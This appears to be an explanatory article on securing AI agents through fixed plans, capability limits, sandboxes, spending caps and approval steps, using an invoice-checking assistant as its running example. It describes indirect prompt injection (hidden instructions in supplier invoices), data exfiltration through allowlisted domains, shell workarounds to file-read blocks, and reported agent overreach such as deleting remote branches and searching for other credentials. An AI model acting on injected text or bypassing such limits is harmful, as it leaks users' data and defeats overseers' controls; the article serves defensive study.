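# Fixed workflows, capability limits and human approval as controls on AI agents

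## Workflows, agents and the limits placed on them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing and making tool calls in a loop. A tool call is the model's request to run an operation, such as reading a file, sending an email or making a payment. Agents write and test software, answer customers' questions and handle office paperwork. In this work, a bad choice can have effects that a bad answer in a chat window does not, such as deleting a file or sending a confidential document outside the company.

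People who deploy agents try to keep them safe in three main ways. They fix the steps in advance, so that the model fills in parts of a procedure but doesn't choose their order. They limit what the agent can do, for instance by giving it access to one folder instead of the whole disk. And they require a person's approval before the agent takes certain actions.

### The agent loop

Developers used the word "agent" for years without agreeing on its meaning. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on the short definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides the loop into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome.

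For example, a user might ask an AI assistant in a company's accounts department to check each of the month's supplier invoices against the company's ledger and report the result to an external auditor. The auditor may receive "summary totals only", not individual invoices, bank details or correspondence. The assistant has four tools, for reading email, reading files, writing files and sending email.

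At the start, the model receives a text containing the user's request, the rule about the auditor and a description of the four tools. It answers with a tool call, perhaps a request to read the emails in the invoices folder. The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so a program around it, called the harness, runs the operation and adds the result to the text. The model then receives the longer text and produces its next request, say to open the ledger because an email mentions an order number. This continues until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of passes.

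The harness sits between the request and the operation, so it can refuse a call or hold it for a person to approve. The results are added to the text from which the model picks its next call. Supplier emails are outside content, meaning anything the agent reads that neither its user nor its developer wrote. Once the assistant has read one, that email is part of the input to every later decision, including what to send to the auditor.

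The agent's state consists of the context, memory, files, available tools and permissions it carries from step to step. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes four stores that hold most of this state. The working context is the text the model reads on each pass. The session history is the full record of the run, which the harness keeps outside the working context. Persistent memory lasts from one run to the next. For example, the assistant might store a note there that a certain supplier always invoices in euros. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, in this case the mailbox and the files.

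The harness keeps moving content between these stores, and Shah and Kathrotia find three ways a move can fail. It can admit unchecked content, as when a false statement in an email becomes a note in memory. It can lose information in rewriting, for example during compaction, when the harness replaces older history with a shorter summary. Or it can restore an earlier state only in part, so that the files revert but the memory does not. Because the agent can change its environment and memory, Shah and Kathrotia recommend that the harness keep current approvals and the audit log in a separate store the agent cannot modify.

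### From a fixed script to an open-ended agent

A workflow is a sequence of steps that a developer fixes. The model may extract a number or draft a paragraph within a step, but it does not decide which step comes next. *Building effective agents*, a guide that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2024, makes the same distinction. In a workflow, the model and its tools follow "predefined code paths", while an agent directs its own process. The distinction is not always sharp, since the guide's workflows include one in which a central model splits the job into subtasks that nobody listed beforehand.

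It is more useful to think of a scale. The invoice job can sit at any of five levels on it.

1. A fixed script. Every evening a program opens the invoices folder, passes each attachment to the model to extract the supplier and the total, compares the totals with the ledger and writes the result to a file. The developer chose every step.
2. A model choosing from a menu. The user types a request in ordinary language and the model picks one of several ready-made operations, such as "list unpaid invoices" or "send the monthly totals to the auditor". Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, call this the action-selector pattern. In their version no result returns to the model, so nothing written in an invoice can affect its choice.
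3. A plan fixed per request. The model reads the user's request and, before it opens any email, writes a list of steps: read the invoices, read the ledger, add up the totals, email them. Software then carries out the list. A new request gets a new plan, which makes this more flexible than a menu.
4. A plan with branches. The list now contains conditions. If the totals agree, email the auditor; if they differ, write a file of discrepancies for the user.
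5. An open-ended agent. There is no list. The assistant reads that a supplier has changed its name, searches older files under the former name, finds a credit note there and recalculates the total.

At the fourth level, the planner must prepare for situations it has not seen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, build plans of this kind for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes every branch before the agent first looks at the screen. Each branch then goes through three stages, called observe, verify and act. One model describes the current screen. A separate model call compares the description with a condition in the plan, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and returns true or false. Ordinary software uses that answer to select a branch before the agent clicks.

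Researchers have not agreed on a standard scale. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, also propose five levels, but order them by how much of the program's flow the model controls. At the lowest level, the program only prints the model's output. At successive levels above that, the model selects between two paths, chooses a tool and its arguments, controls a loop, and finally writes and runs new code. They argue that risk to people grows as users hand over control. For protection against outside content, it matters just as much when the sequence is fixed. The same four steps are safer if the model writes them before it opens the first email than after.

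Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems, where a developer cannot predict the number of steps or write down a fixed path, and suggests the simplest workable design for everything else. A supplier's change of name is a small example of an open-ended problem. A script would report a missing invoice and stop, leaving an employee to search for it.

The flexibility makes the agent's course harder to foresee, even without an attacker. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, write a conventional processing step as

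$$s_{k+1} = f_k(s_k, x_k)$$

where $s_k$ is the state before step $k$, $x_k$ is the input and $s_{k+1}$ is the state after it. The same state and input should always give the same next state. Language models do not reliably meet that condition, even under settings intended to make them repeatable. In a workflow the variation may go no further than the wording of one field. In an open-ended agent a small difference can lead to another tool call, which returns other information, from which the model makes its next choice.

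### Control flow and data flow

One line of the invoice job, written as code, is enough to separate two things that an attacker might try to influence:

`if invoice_total == ledger_total: send_email(to=auditor, body=summary)`

Control flow is which tool calls run, in what order and under what conditions. Here it consists of the test and the email that depends on it. Data flow is which values go into the arguments of tool calls and into the conditions that choose between branches. Here those values are the two totals, the address stored in `auditor` and the text stored in `summary`.

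Foerster and colleagues treat the protection of each as a separate security property, since a system can have the first without the second. If software runs the line exactly as it stands, no supplier can add a second email to it. But `invoice_total` comes from an invoice that a supplier wrote, so the supplier can influence whether the email is sent. The supplier's words may also end up in `summary`. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that must send the day's schedule to its user's boss. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a step to the plan, but it can change the body of the email.

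In an open-ended agent, the model composes each call from everything in its context, so the text of one invoice can affect both which call the model makes and the values in that call.

### Mistakes, overreach and injected instructions

If the auditor receives the complete invoices, including bank details, the remedy depends on how this happened.

The model may simply have made a mistake, such as attaching the wrong file because two have similar names. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a 2026 account of permission controls in the company's coding agent, describes similar mistakes in which an agent misjudges how far an action reaches, such as deleting a shared resource that it took for a test copy.

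Overreach is an action that goes beyond the task the user set. For example, the totals do not match, so the assistant attaches the invoices to help the auditor find the discrepancy. It has read the files correctly, but nobody authorised it to attach the invoices. In one case that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a code repository, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. In another, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic notes that such behaviour is hard to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving. The term applies whatever the cause of the action, so it includes overreach brought about by an attacker.

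Attackers usually use indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in outside content so that an agent reading it will follow them. For example, a line of white text in a supplier's PDF might say that the auditor now requires all original invoices, leading an assistant to attach them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term. Most earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could instead leave text where an application was likely to retrieve it, such as on a web page or in an email, without interacting with the application directly. They also foresaw that an injected instruction could copy itself into an agent's memory and persist after the session ended.

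*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares prompt injection with an older attack to explain why a model may follow an instruction in an invoice. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the user's entry to the database so that it can never be treated as a command. Language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, and has no built-in distinction between the user's instruction and the invoice. Training and labelling can make an injection less likely to succeed, but David C doubts that anyone will remove the weakness altogether, and advises designers to assume that an attacker can misdirect the model.

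Anthropic's account lists a further cause, a misaligned model that pursues its own goal. As with the other causes, something must block the call at the moment of action.

### What each control is for

Fixing a workflow's steps in advance keeps outside content from adding an action. If the plan contains one email to one address, an instruction hidden in an invoice cannot make the agent send another. Fixed steps also prevent overreach that begins during the run, because the agent cannot insert a step. They offer little protection when the plan itself is wrong.

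A capability limit restricts which tools, arguments, data, destinations or amounts an agent can use, and is enforced outside the model. The harness might accept only the auditor's address as a destination, or open only the invoices folder. Such a limit should cap the damage from an error, overreach or an attack. David C recommends such safeguards, which do not depend on a model's judgement, because without them a successful injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

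An approval step holds an action until a person allows or refuses it. It is meant to catch actions that a capability limit lets through but the user would not want. Software can easily compare an address with a list, but checking whether an attachment contains "summary totals only" requires judging its meaning, and the same words may be harmless in one message and confidential in another. Some systems replace the person with an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks actions.

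Deployed products already rely heavily on limits and approvals. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, identify three widely used mechanisms: configuring the agent's scope, approving actions at runtime and writing policies. The policies include standing rules that a user or developer sets before the run to allow or forbid a class of actions, or to require the agent to ask first. Fixing the steps is an earlier decision about how to build the system.

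With all these controls, someone sets a limit based on what is known at the start, but the agent makes its later choices based on what it has since read and stored. On Monday the user allows the assistant to email the auditor. By Thursday it has read two hundred invoices, saved a supplier's false claim about what the auditor needs, and lost the words "summary totals only" when the harness shortened its history. It still has permission to send email, but it now works from different information. It may also have sent several sets of totals that were each acceptable but together let the auditor work out individual invoices. Wang and colleagues argue that users cannot list every necessary permission beforehand, because new sub-goals appear during the work. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes the same problem within a single task, where permissions should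 appear, combine and expire as the agent moves between branches, but an agent that enters an unforeseen branch may still hold permissions intended for another.

One response is to let permissions depend on what the agent has read. David C reports a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Applied strictly, the rule would keep the invoice assistant from finishing its job. No supplier has the right to write to the auditor in the company's name, so the assistant would lose the tool it needs for that as soon as it read its first supplier email.

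## Limiting what the agent can do at all

The invoice assistant needs to read one folder of emails and one ledger, write one report and email one auditor. Under the principle of least privilege, an old rule of computer security, it should have only that access. A login alone is too coarse to enforce this. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a valid credential may let an agent into a system but does not establish which actions it may take there.

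A model will usually follow a limit written into its prompt, such as "email only the auditor", but nothing blocks a call that breaks it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 38 of them the model ignored an explicit instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of its context during compaction. Public reports like these can show how controls fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

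A prompt is even weaker against attackers, who can phrase an injected instruction in endless ways, as Willison points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). A check run by separate software gives the same result no matter what the model has read.

### Tools, arguments and recipients

The harness enforces the tool list by offering the model only the listed tools and refusing calls to any others. Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed Up For*, give an example from AgentDojo, a common test for agents with simulated banking, travel and office tools. The user asks the agent to refund a payment to a certain account number. The simulated bank has eleven tools, including one that changes the user's password, but the refund needs only the two that look up recent transactions and send money. If the harness withholds the other nine, the agent cannot change the password,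 even if an attacker injects an instruction to do so. This protection depends on the list staying short, and some agents gain tools during a run.

A single broad tool can make a carefully limited list of tools ineffective. Most coding agents have a shell, a tool that runs any command the model writes. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the shell offered a way around a rule on another tool. For example, the harness blocked the file-reading tool from opening a file, and the agent printed the same file with a shell command. Willison describes a demonstration in November 2025 in which Google's coding tool Antigravity got around a block on reading a credentials file in this way.

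After choosing the tools, the builder limits their arguments. The harness compares each recipient, account number or file path with an allowlist, which is a list of permitted values. This works well for values with a fixed meaning, such as the auditor's address, but badly for shell commands, because a command is a small program whose effects are not all visible in its text. If the harness blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, the agent can still delete them with `unlink`, `find -delete` or Python's `os.remove`. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which a filter that checked the text of commands missed what a command did.

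Cardei and colleagues tested enforcing tool and argument allowlists while the model was still writing the call. They used diffusion language models. Most language models write from left to right, but these start with a full-length sequence of noise or placeholders and revise it over many steps. Each step has four parts.

1. The model predicts, for every position in the output, how probable each token is.
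2. Software takes the most probable token at each position and looks for tool names, recipients and other fields that the policy covers.
3. Within those fields, it suppresses tokens that cannot form part of a permitted value.
4. The model continues from the corrected prediction.

The correction in the third part solves

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{y \in F} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y \,\|\, \hat{x})$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the model's prediction, $F$ is the set of predictions that the policy permits and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The software therefore changes the prediction as little as the policy allows. It also checks whole values. If the policy permits Alice and Bob, and the model writes these names as "Al-ice" and "B-ob", the software rejects "Al-ob".

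An attacking program had up to 100 tries at each pairing of a user's task with a malicious goal, and used another model's criticism to improve its next attempt. The results below are for the model DiffusionGemma. The attack success rate is the share of pairings in which the attacker succeeded.

| AgentDojo tasks | Attack success, no limits | Attack success, hand-checked limits | Attack success, model-written limits | User tasks completed, no limits | User tasks completed, hand-checked limits |
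|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 95.2% | 0% | 0% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 28.6% | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 51.7% |
| Travel | 74.1% | 0% | 0% | 25.2% | 68.8% |
| Banking | 77.8% | 0% | 9.0–12.5% | 54.2% | 44.4% |

The zeros for hand-checked limits are a best case, because people revised each policy over several rounds. In the model-written condition, one of three commercial models wrote the policy once, using the user's request, the tool descriptions and the available constraints, but no outside content. The models' banking policies still let some attacks through. The argument check also leaves a field open if the software cannot derive a permitted value from trusted information. This matters for payments because a user who asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file has not named the payee.

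The researchers also applied the hand-checked policies only once, at the last step of writing. Attack success stayed at 0% in three groups of tasks and rose to 1.6% in Slack, but the agent completed only 35.5% of the Slack tasks and none of the banking tasks. Most of the protection came from the allowlist. Enforcing it throughout the writing helped the agent complete its tasks, because the model could adapt the rest of the call to a corrected field.

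### Files, network and sandbox

Read and write access need separate limits. The invoice assistant needs to read the ledger but not to change it. The harness can enforce these limits in its own file tools, but shell commands need a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system blocks access to files or network addresses outside a permitted set. The block applies to the file or address itself, so it works whichever command the agent tries.

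Deciding where to draw the boundary is harder. Zhong and colleagues found that 207 reports described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Of those where the extent of the harm was clear, 42% involved something outside the project folder, such as system files or credentials. But agents often have good reason to work outside that folder. Installing a software package, for example, may change shared folders. In 41 of the 290 reports, the sandbox didn't suit the work. Some sandboxes blocked tests and builds, and the harness then offered to run the failed command again without the sandbox. After enough of these offers, users turned the sandbox off. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it, which the agent can still delete.

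Builders usually limit an agent's network access by listing the domains it may contact. A domain name identifies a server but not the person who will receive the data, and Willison has collected several cases where these lists failed for that reason. Anthropic's office agent Claude Cowork could contact few domains by default, but one was Anthropic's own service, and security researchers got the agent to upload a user's files there under an attacker's account. The customer-records company Salesforce kept a domain on its list after the registration expired, and researchers bought it. In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing requests to stop data from leaving. Willison approves of it because the restriction does not depend on a model's judgement. With the setting on, injected text can still reach the model and distort its answer.

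These limits work only if someone configures the boundary correctly. In 2026, test agents at several AI laboratories reached real systems because their isolation was misconfigured.

### Spending and rate caps

Suppose the company also lets the assistant pay suppliers. With a limit of $c$ dollars a payment and $n$ payments a day, the most it can lose in a day is $nc$. A daily cap of $D$ dollars changes this to

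$$L_{\max} = \min(nc,\; D)$$

If an agent can make 40 payments a day of up to $100 each, it can lose $4,000 in a day. A daily cap of $500 limits the loss to $500, whatever the agent decides. The bank, or a program between the agent and the bank, keeps the running total and refuses the sixth payment of $100. If the agent were only instructed to spend no more than $500 a day, the model would have to add up its own payments, perhaps from a history that the harness has already shortened.

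The cap must cover every way the agent can send money. AgentDojo's simulated bank has one tool for immediate payments, another for scheduling payments and a third for changing scheduled ones. A cap on the first tool alone would leave the other two uncapped. The total also resets, so an error that nobody notices for a week can cost $3,500. Willison recommends a similar limit for coding agents: any cloud credentials they can see should belong to accounts with strict spending limits and no live services, so that a thief gains little.

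A spending cap limits how much the agent can lose, but it does not help the agent choose which payments to make. The assistant can still send its entire $500 daily limit to a fraudster, and the genuine bills must then wait until the next day. Lowering the cap reduces the possible loss, but it also reduces the useful work the assistant can do.

Practitioners have also seen agents with broad file access do more than the user asked. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission created extra files and edited the project's README, the document that introduces a project to readers. Neither agent necessarily exceeded its permissions. The interviews rely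 on memory and cannot show how common this behaviour is. The researchers also tried a survey question about unexpected behaviour, but dropped it after a trial because the fixed answers were too restrictive.

A third interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then continued by another route, and could not tell whether that route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues distinguish refusing one action, such as reading a password file, from ruling out every approach that needs the password. Software can block the single action by checking the file path, but ruling out every approach requires judging what the agent is trying to achieve.

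### Reversibility

Harm matters less if someone can undo it. Where Zhong and colleagues could establish the outcome, recovery was easy in 31% of cases and took substantial effort in 29%. In the remaining 40%, the users lost some or all of the data for good. The model can skip an instruction to make a backup, so other software has to keep the old version. Git, which most developers use to record changes to their code, covers only the files it has been told to track, and it stores their history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete.

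Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps every change an agent makes separate from the original files until the user commits it. The agent cannot commit changes itself. When the agent opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS gives it a copy, and when the agent deletes a file, YoloFS only hides the file from the agent. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what changed, so that the agent can return to an earlier state.

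With YoloFS, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other 3, the damage looked like part of the job, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less. These are the designers' own tests, and only 11 tasks had hidden side effects.

No file system can take back a secret once it has left the computer, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent reads a sensitive path. Mandl and colleagues make a similar point about business processes, where a later step can sometimes compensate for an earlier one, as a refund does for a payment. An effect that nobody can reverse or compensate for, such as the email to the auditor, may need a check before it happens.

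### Private data, outside content and outward communication

Some capabilities are dangerous mainly in combination. Willison calls three of them the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an instruction injected into the untrusted content can make it send the private data to an attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft. The invoice assistant has all three, since it can read the ledger, receives supplier emails and can send email.

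Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as the human approval Meta suggests. Meta's last property is broader than Willison's because it also covers an agent that deletes records without sending anything out. Builders can apply Meta's rule by limiting the agent's tools and network access before they know of any particular attack. Willison thinks outward communication is usually the easiest of his three properties to remove.

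An agent's ability to communicate outward is not always obvious. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain images held on outside servers, and when the user opened the email, the request for the image could carry data to an attacker. Because emailing the user looks harmless, someone assessing this agent might have counted only two of its three properties.

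Meta's diagram labels the overlap of any two properties "Safe", but an agent with only two can still do harm. An agent that reads web pages and posts to a company's public site may have no private data, yet an injected instruction could make it publish falsehoods. The rule also addresses only prompt injection. In the file-damage reports, Zhong and colleagues identified prompt injection as a cause in 21 cases and a wrong action by the model in 130. The rule counts properties by session, but injected text can persist in an agent's memory after the session ends. Many useful jobs, including the invoice job, need all three properties, so their safety depends on the supervisor.

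Meta offered the rule as a stopgap until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Some at Anthropic think that time is close. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 attack attempts succeeded in an outside evaluation of the company's coding agent with an automated reviewer switched on. However, the evaluators had optimised the attacks against an older model, not the system under test, which can make a large difference. In Cardei and colleagues' experiments, fixed attacks on the Slack tasks succeeded against the unprotected agent 5.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for attacks that adapted to it. Willison wants more independent confirmation and still prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. On this evidence, he is right to limit access as well as use a reviewer.

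### How limits loosen in use

Limits get in the way of work, and the people using the agent can often change them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask before it runs a shell command, unless a standing rule already allows it. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule. It reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules for an interpreter such as Python, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or of those with a rule. A rule that allows Python permits nearly everything, even though it looks narrow, because a Python program can delete files, read credentials or start any other program.

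The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed. Anthropic published these figures to support its automated reviewer, so it had an interest in showing that the older controls work badly. Still, the figures describe users' actual settings, which are better evidence than what users say they do.

A single approval can create a broad rule. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in one file. Codex asks for permission and offers the option "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i" (sed -i is a command that edits files in place). A user who picks this option to save time also allows later edits to other files. In another case, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the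 agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Finer limits might give people less reason to remove them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56.1% of those who answered the questions on permissions wanted more detailed control over what agents can access. One respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to watch them constantly. YoloFS lets a user decide on access to an unforeseen file when the agent first tries to open it, and the decision then covers every command that touches the file. Anthropic's Claude Code instead suspends the broadest allow-rules, those that would permit arbitrary code, while its automated reviewer is on. The rules stay in the user's settings and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

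## Fixing the steps before the agent reads outside content

Capability limits restrict which calls an agent can make, but the model still chooses among the permitted calls after it has read outside content. A builder can prevent that content from influencing the choice by having the model write its whole plan first, from the user's request alone, and letting ordinary software carry it out. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes the sequence of actions in such a system as "locked in" before the agent encounters anything malicious.

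### The invoice job as a plan

Suppose the user asks the assistant to check the month's invoices against the ledger and send the auditor a total for each supplier. From this request and the descriptions of its tools, the model writes a short program:

```
emails = read_email(folder="invoices")
ledger = read_file("ledger.csv")
rows   = extract(emails, fields=["supplier", "amount"])
report = compare(rows, ledger)
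write_file("report.csv", report)
send_email(to=AUDITOR, attachment="report.csv")
```

In `extract`, a second model with no tools reads the emails and returns a supplier and an amount for each invoice. Ordinary software runs the other five lines. `compare` adds up the amounts for each supplier and compares the totals with the ledger's figures, and `AUDITOR` is an address from the company's own settings.

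This design provides control-flow integrity, the guarantee that outside content cannot add a step the trusted plan does not contain. Let $r$ be the request together with the tool descriptions, $x$ all the outside content the agent will meet, and $\pi$ the planner, meaning the model that writes the program. Then

$$p = \pi(r), \qquad C(p, x) \subseteq S(p)$$

where $p$ is the program, $S(p)$ is the set of calls written in it, and $C(p, x)$ is the set of calls that run when the outside content is $x$. The planner never receives $x$, so nothing the suppliers write can change the program. The software runs only calls that appear in the program, so no $x$ can make it run any other. If the program contains conditions or loops, $x$ can still affect which of its calls run and how often, which leaves room for branch steering.

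The argument rests on three assumptions. First, the request and the tool descriptions must be trustworthy. A user can unknowingly break this assumption by pasting text from an attacker's website into the request. Second, the interpreter, the software that runs the program, must be correct. Third, the program must not be rewritten in response to outside content. For example, if `extract` fails because a supplier sent a scanned image, showing the planner the error message and asking for a new program would break this assumption if the message quotes the supplier's email.

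Suppose a supplier hides an instruction in an invoice for any AI model to forward the whole folder to an outside address. The model that reads the invoice has no tools, and the program has no code that forwards anything.

The supplier can still alter the contents of report.csv, even when every call runs as planned. Suppose it charged $1,200 for goods that the ledger lists at $1,000, and hid a line telling the model to record $1,000. `extract` would return that figure, `compare` would find no difference, and the auditor would receive a report in which nothing looks wrong. The supplier could also include a message to the auditor in its own name, perhaps with a false telephone number for queries.

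### Six design patterns

In June 2025 Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described six design patterns based on the principle that untrusted input must not be able to trigger a harmful action once a model has read it. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern gives up some tasks to protect others.

The action selector, the menu described earlier, keeps every tool result away from the model. It suits a customer-service chatbot with a few standard actions, such as linking to a customer's last order, but the chatbot must refuse any request its developers did not foresee.

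In plan-then-execute, the agent receives tool results, but they cannot change which steps it takes. An injection can still change the values used in each step, which may be enough to cause harm if the tools are broad. For example, if an assistant's plan contains only the commands for finding and moving files, injected text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving the agent only the tool that its current step needs, so that it cannot send email while adding up figures. Plan-then-execute suits jobs whose steps can be worked out from the request, as in most email and calendar work.

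Map-reduce isolates documents from one another. To find this month's invoices in a folder, software gives each file to a separate model that has no tools and can answer only yes or no. It then passes the matching files to the step that emails the accounts department. A malicious file can cause a model to count it as an invoice, but it cannot affect the answers about other files. Its author could have achieved the same result by sending a real invoice. The protection ends if the model that writes the email reads the text of the files. Sorting files and screening job applications suit this pattern because each document needs only a small, separate judgement.

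In the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees outside content, while a quarantined model reads outside content but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable. The privileged model can use the variable's name in a later call, and the software fills in the value when the call runs. An injection can still change that value. If the quarantined model has also received private data, an injection might make it use invisible characters to hide some of that data in a drafted reply. The pattern suits email and booking assistants because their next step rarely needs to depend on outside text.

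In code-then-execute, the privileged model writes a complete program, such as the invoice plan, that can call both tools and quarantined models. As in the dual-model pattern, the separation prevents outside content from changing the code, but the weakness is that this content can still change the values the code uses. Code-then-execute suits jobs with several steps whose inputs have a predictable form.

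Context minimisation protects against malicious instructions in the user's own message. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add instructions to give a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, then the software deletes the customer's message before the model writes its answer. The message can still influence the query, but not the wording of the quote. This suits public chatbots, whose users may be hostile.

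### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is a leading code-then-execute system. It adds a record of where each value came from, so that software can also check the data flow. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's parts and proposes an extension.

1. The planner receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a form of Python.
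2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls in it.
3. Where the program needs a fact from free text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which returns a structured value such as a date or an amount.
4. The interpreter attaches a tag to each value to record its source, and carries the tags over to any new value computed from it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small Python function. The policy examines the call and the tags on its arguments, and allows or refuses the call with a reason.

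The planner has to write code for results it has not seen, so it must know their format in advance, whereas an ordinary agent can look at a result and work the format out. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applied CaMeL to two benchmarks and had to add a full description of the output to every tool. The paper treats this as a modest job that a developer does once for each set of tools. The programs are fairly short. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged 52 lines, with about five tool calls and four branches.

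CaMeL's policies check one call at a time. *CaMeLoT* points out that CaMeL has no natural way to state a rule about a whole run, such as that the agent must eventually report every discrepancy it finds.

### Labels and policies

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the usual labels and two basic policies. One label records trust. A value is either trusted or untrusted, and anything computed from an untrusted value is itself untrusted. The other label records secrecy, as a list of the people who may read the value. If $z$ comes from $x$ and $y$, its label is

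$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

where $\sqcup$ combines two labels into one at least as strict as either. For lists of readers, it keeps only the people on both lists.

The trusted-action policy allows a call only if the decision to make it and every argument the builder marks as sensitive came from trusted sources. The permitted-flow policy allows a call to send data out only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

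If the builder marks the attachment, report.csv, as sensitive, the interpreter blocks the email because every invoice amount in the report comes from a supplier. The auditor then receives neither the false $1,000 nor the genuine figures. If the builder marks only the recipient as sensitive, the email goes out with the false figure.

Permitted flow creates another difficulty. Suppose a clerk and the finance director may read the invoices, while the clerk, the director and the auditor may read the ledger. The report's readers are then

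$$\{\text{clerk}, \text{director}\} \cap \{\text{clerk}, \text{director}, \text{auditor}\} = \{\text{clerk}, \text{director}\}$$

The auditor is not among them, even though the auditor is allowed to have the totals. A label records where a value came from but not how much it reveals, so a person has to decide whether the totals can be released. Kolluri and colleagues avoid some of these refusals by allowing outgoing data that satisfies either policy. Under that rule, the email could still go out because the user's own request led to it.

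The builder can also restrict what `extract` returns, for example by allowing only supplier names from the ledger's list and numbers for the amounts. This prevents a supplier from sending the auditor a message, but the supplier could still get $1,000 recorded in place of $1,200. To catch the false amount, the company needs another source for the correct amount, such as an electronic invoice that software can read without a model.

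### FIDES

FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), uses the same kinds of labels but does not plan everything in advance. Its planner works in a loop and chooses one tool call at a time. After each call, software compares the label on each part of the result with the label on the planner's context. It shows the planner the parts whose labels are no stricter than the context's and replaces the rest with variable names. For example, the planner might see an email's date but only a variable name in place of the body.

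As long as the planner sees only trusted material, each choice is still independent of untrusted content:

$$a_{k+1} = \pi(r, t_1, \dots, t_k)$$

Here $a_{k+1}$ is the next call and $t_1, \dots, t_k$ are the trusted parts of the results so far. The planner can therefore respond to results, but only to their trusted parts.

Some tasks require the planner to choose its next step based on content hidden from it. Suppose the user wants the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner queries a quarantined model, which must answer yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the meeting details into a variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool. An attacker can cause a false "yes" but cannot send the planner an instruction through a yes-or-no answer. FIDES includes each value's type in its label,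 so a policy can let a yes-or-no answer influence an action while blocking free text from the same email.

The planner in FIDES can also open a variable and read all of it, which CaMeL's planner can never do. FIDES can therefore read a document and answer questions about it as an ordinary agent would, but it relies on policy checks to prevent the document from causing harm. Once the planner has read the variable, its context becomes untrusted and the policies block consequential calls.

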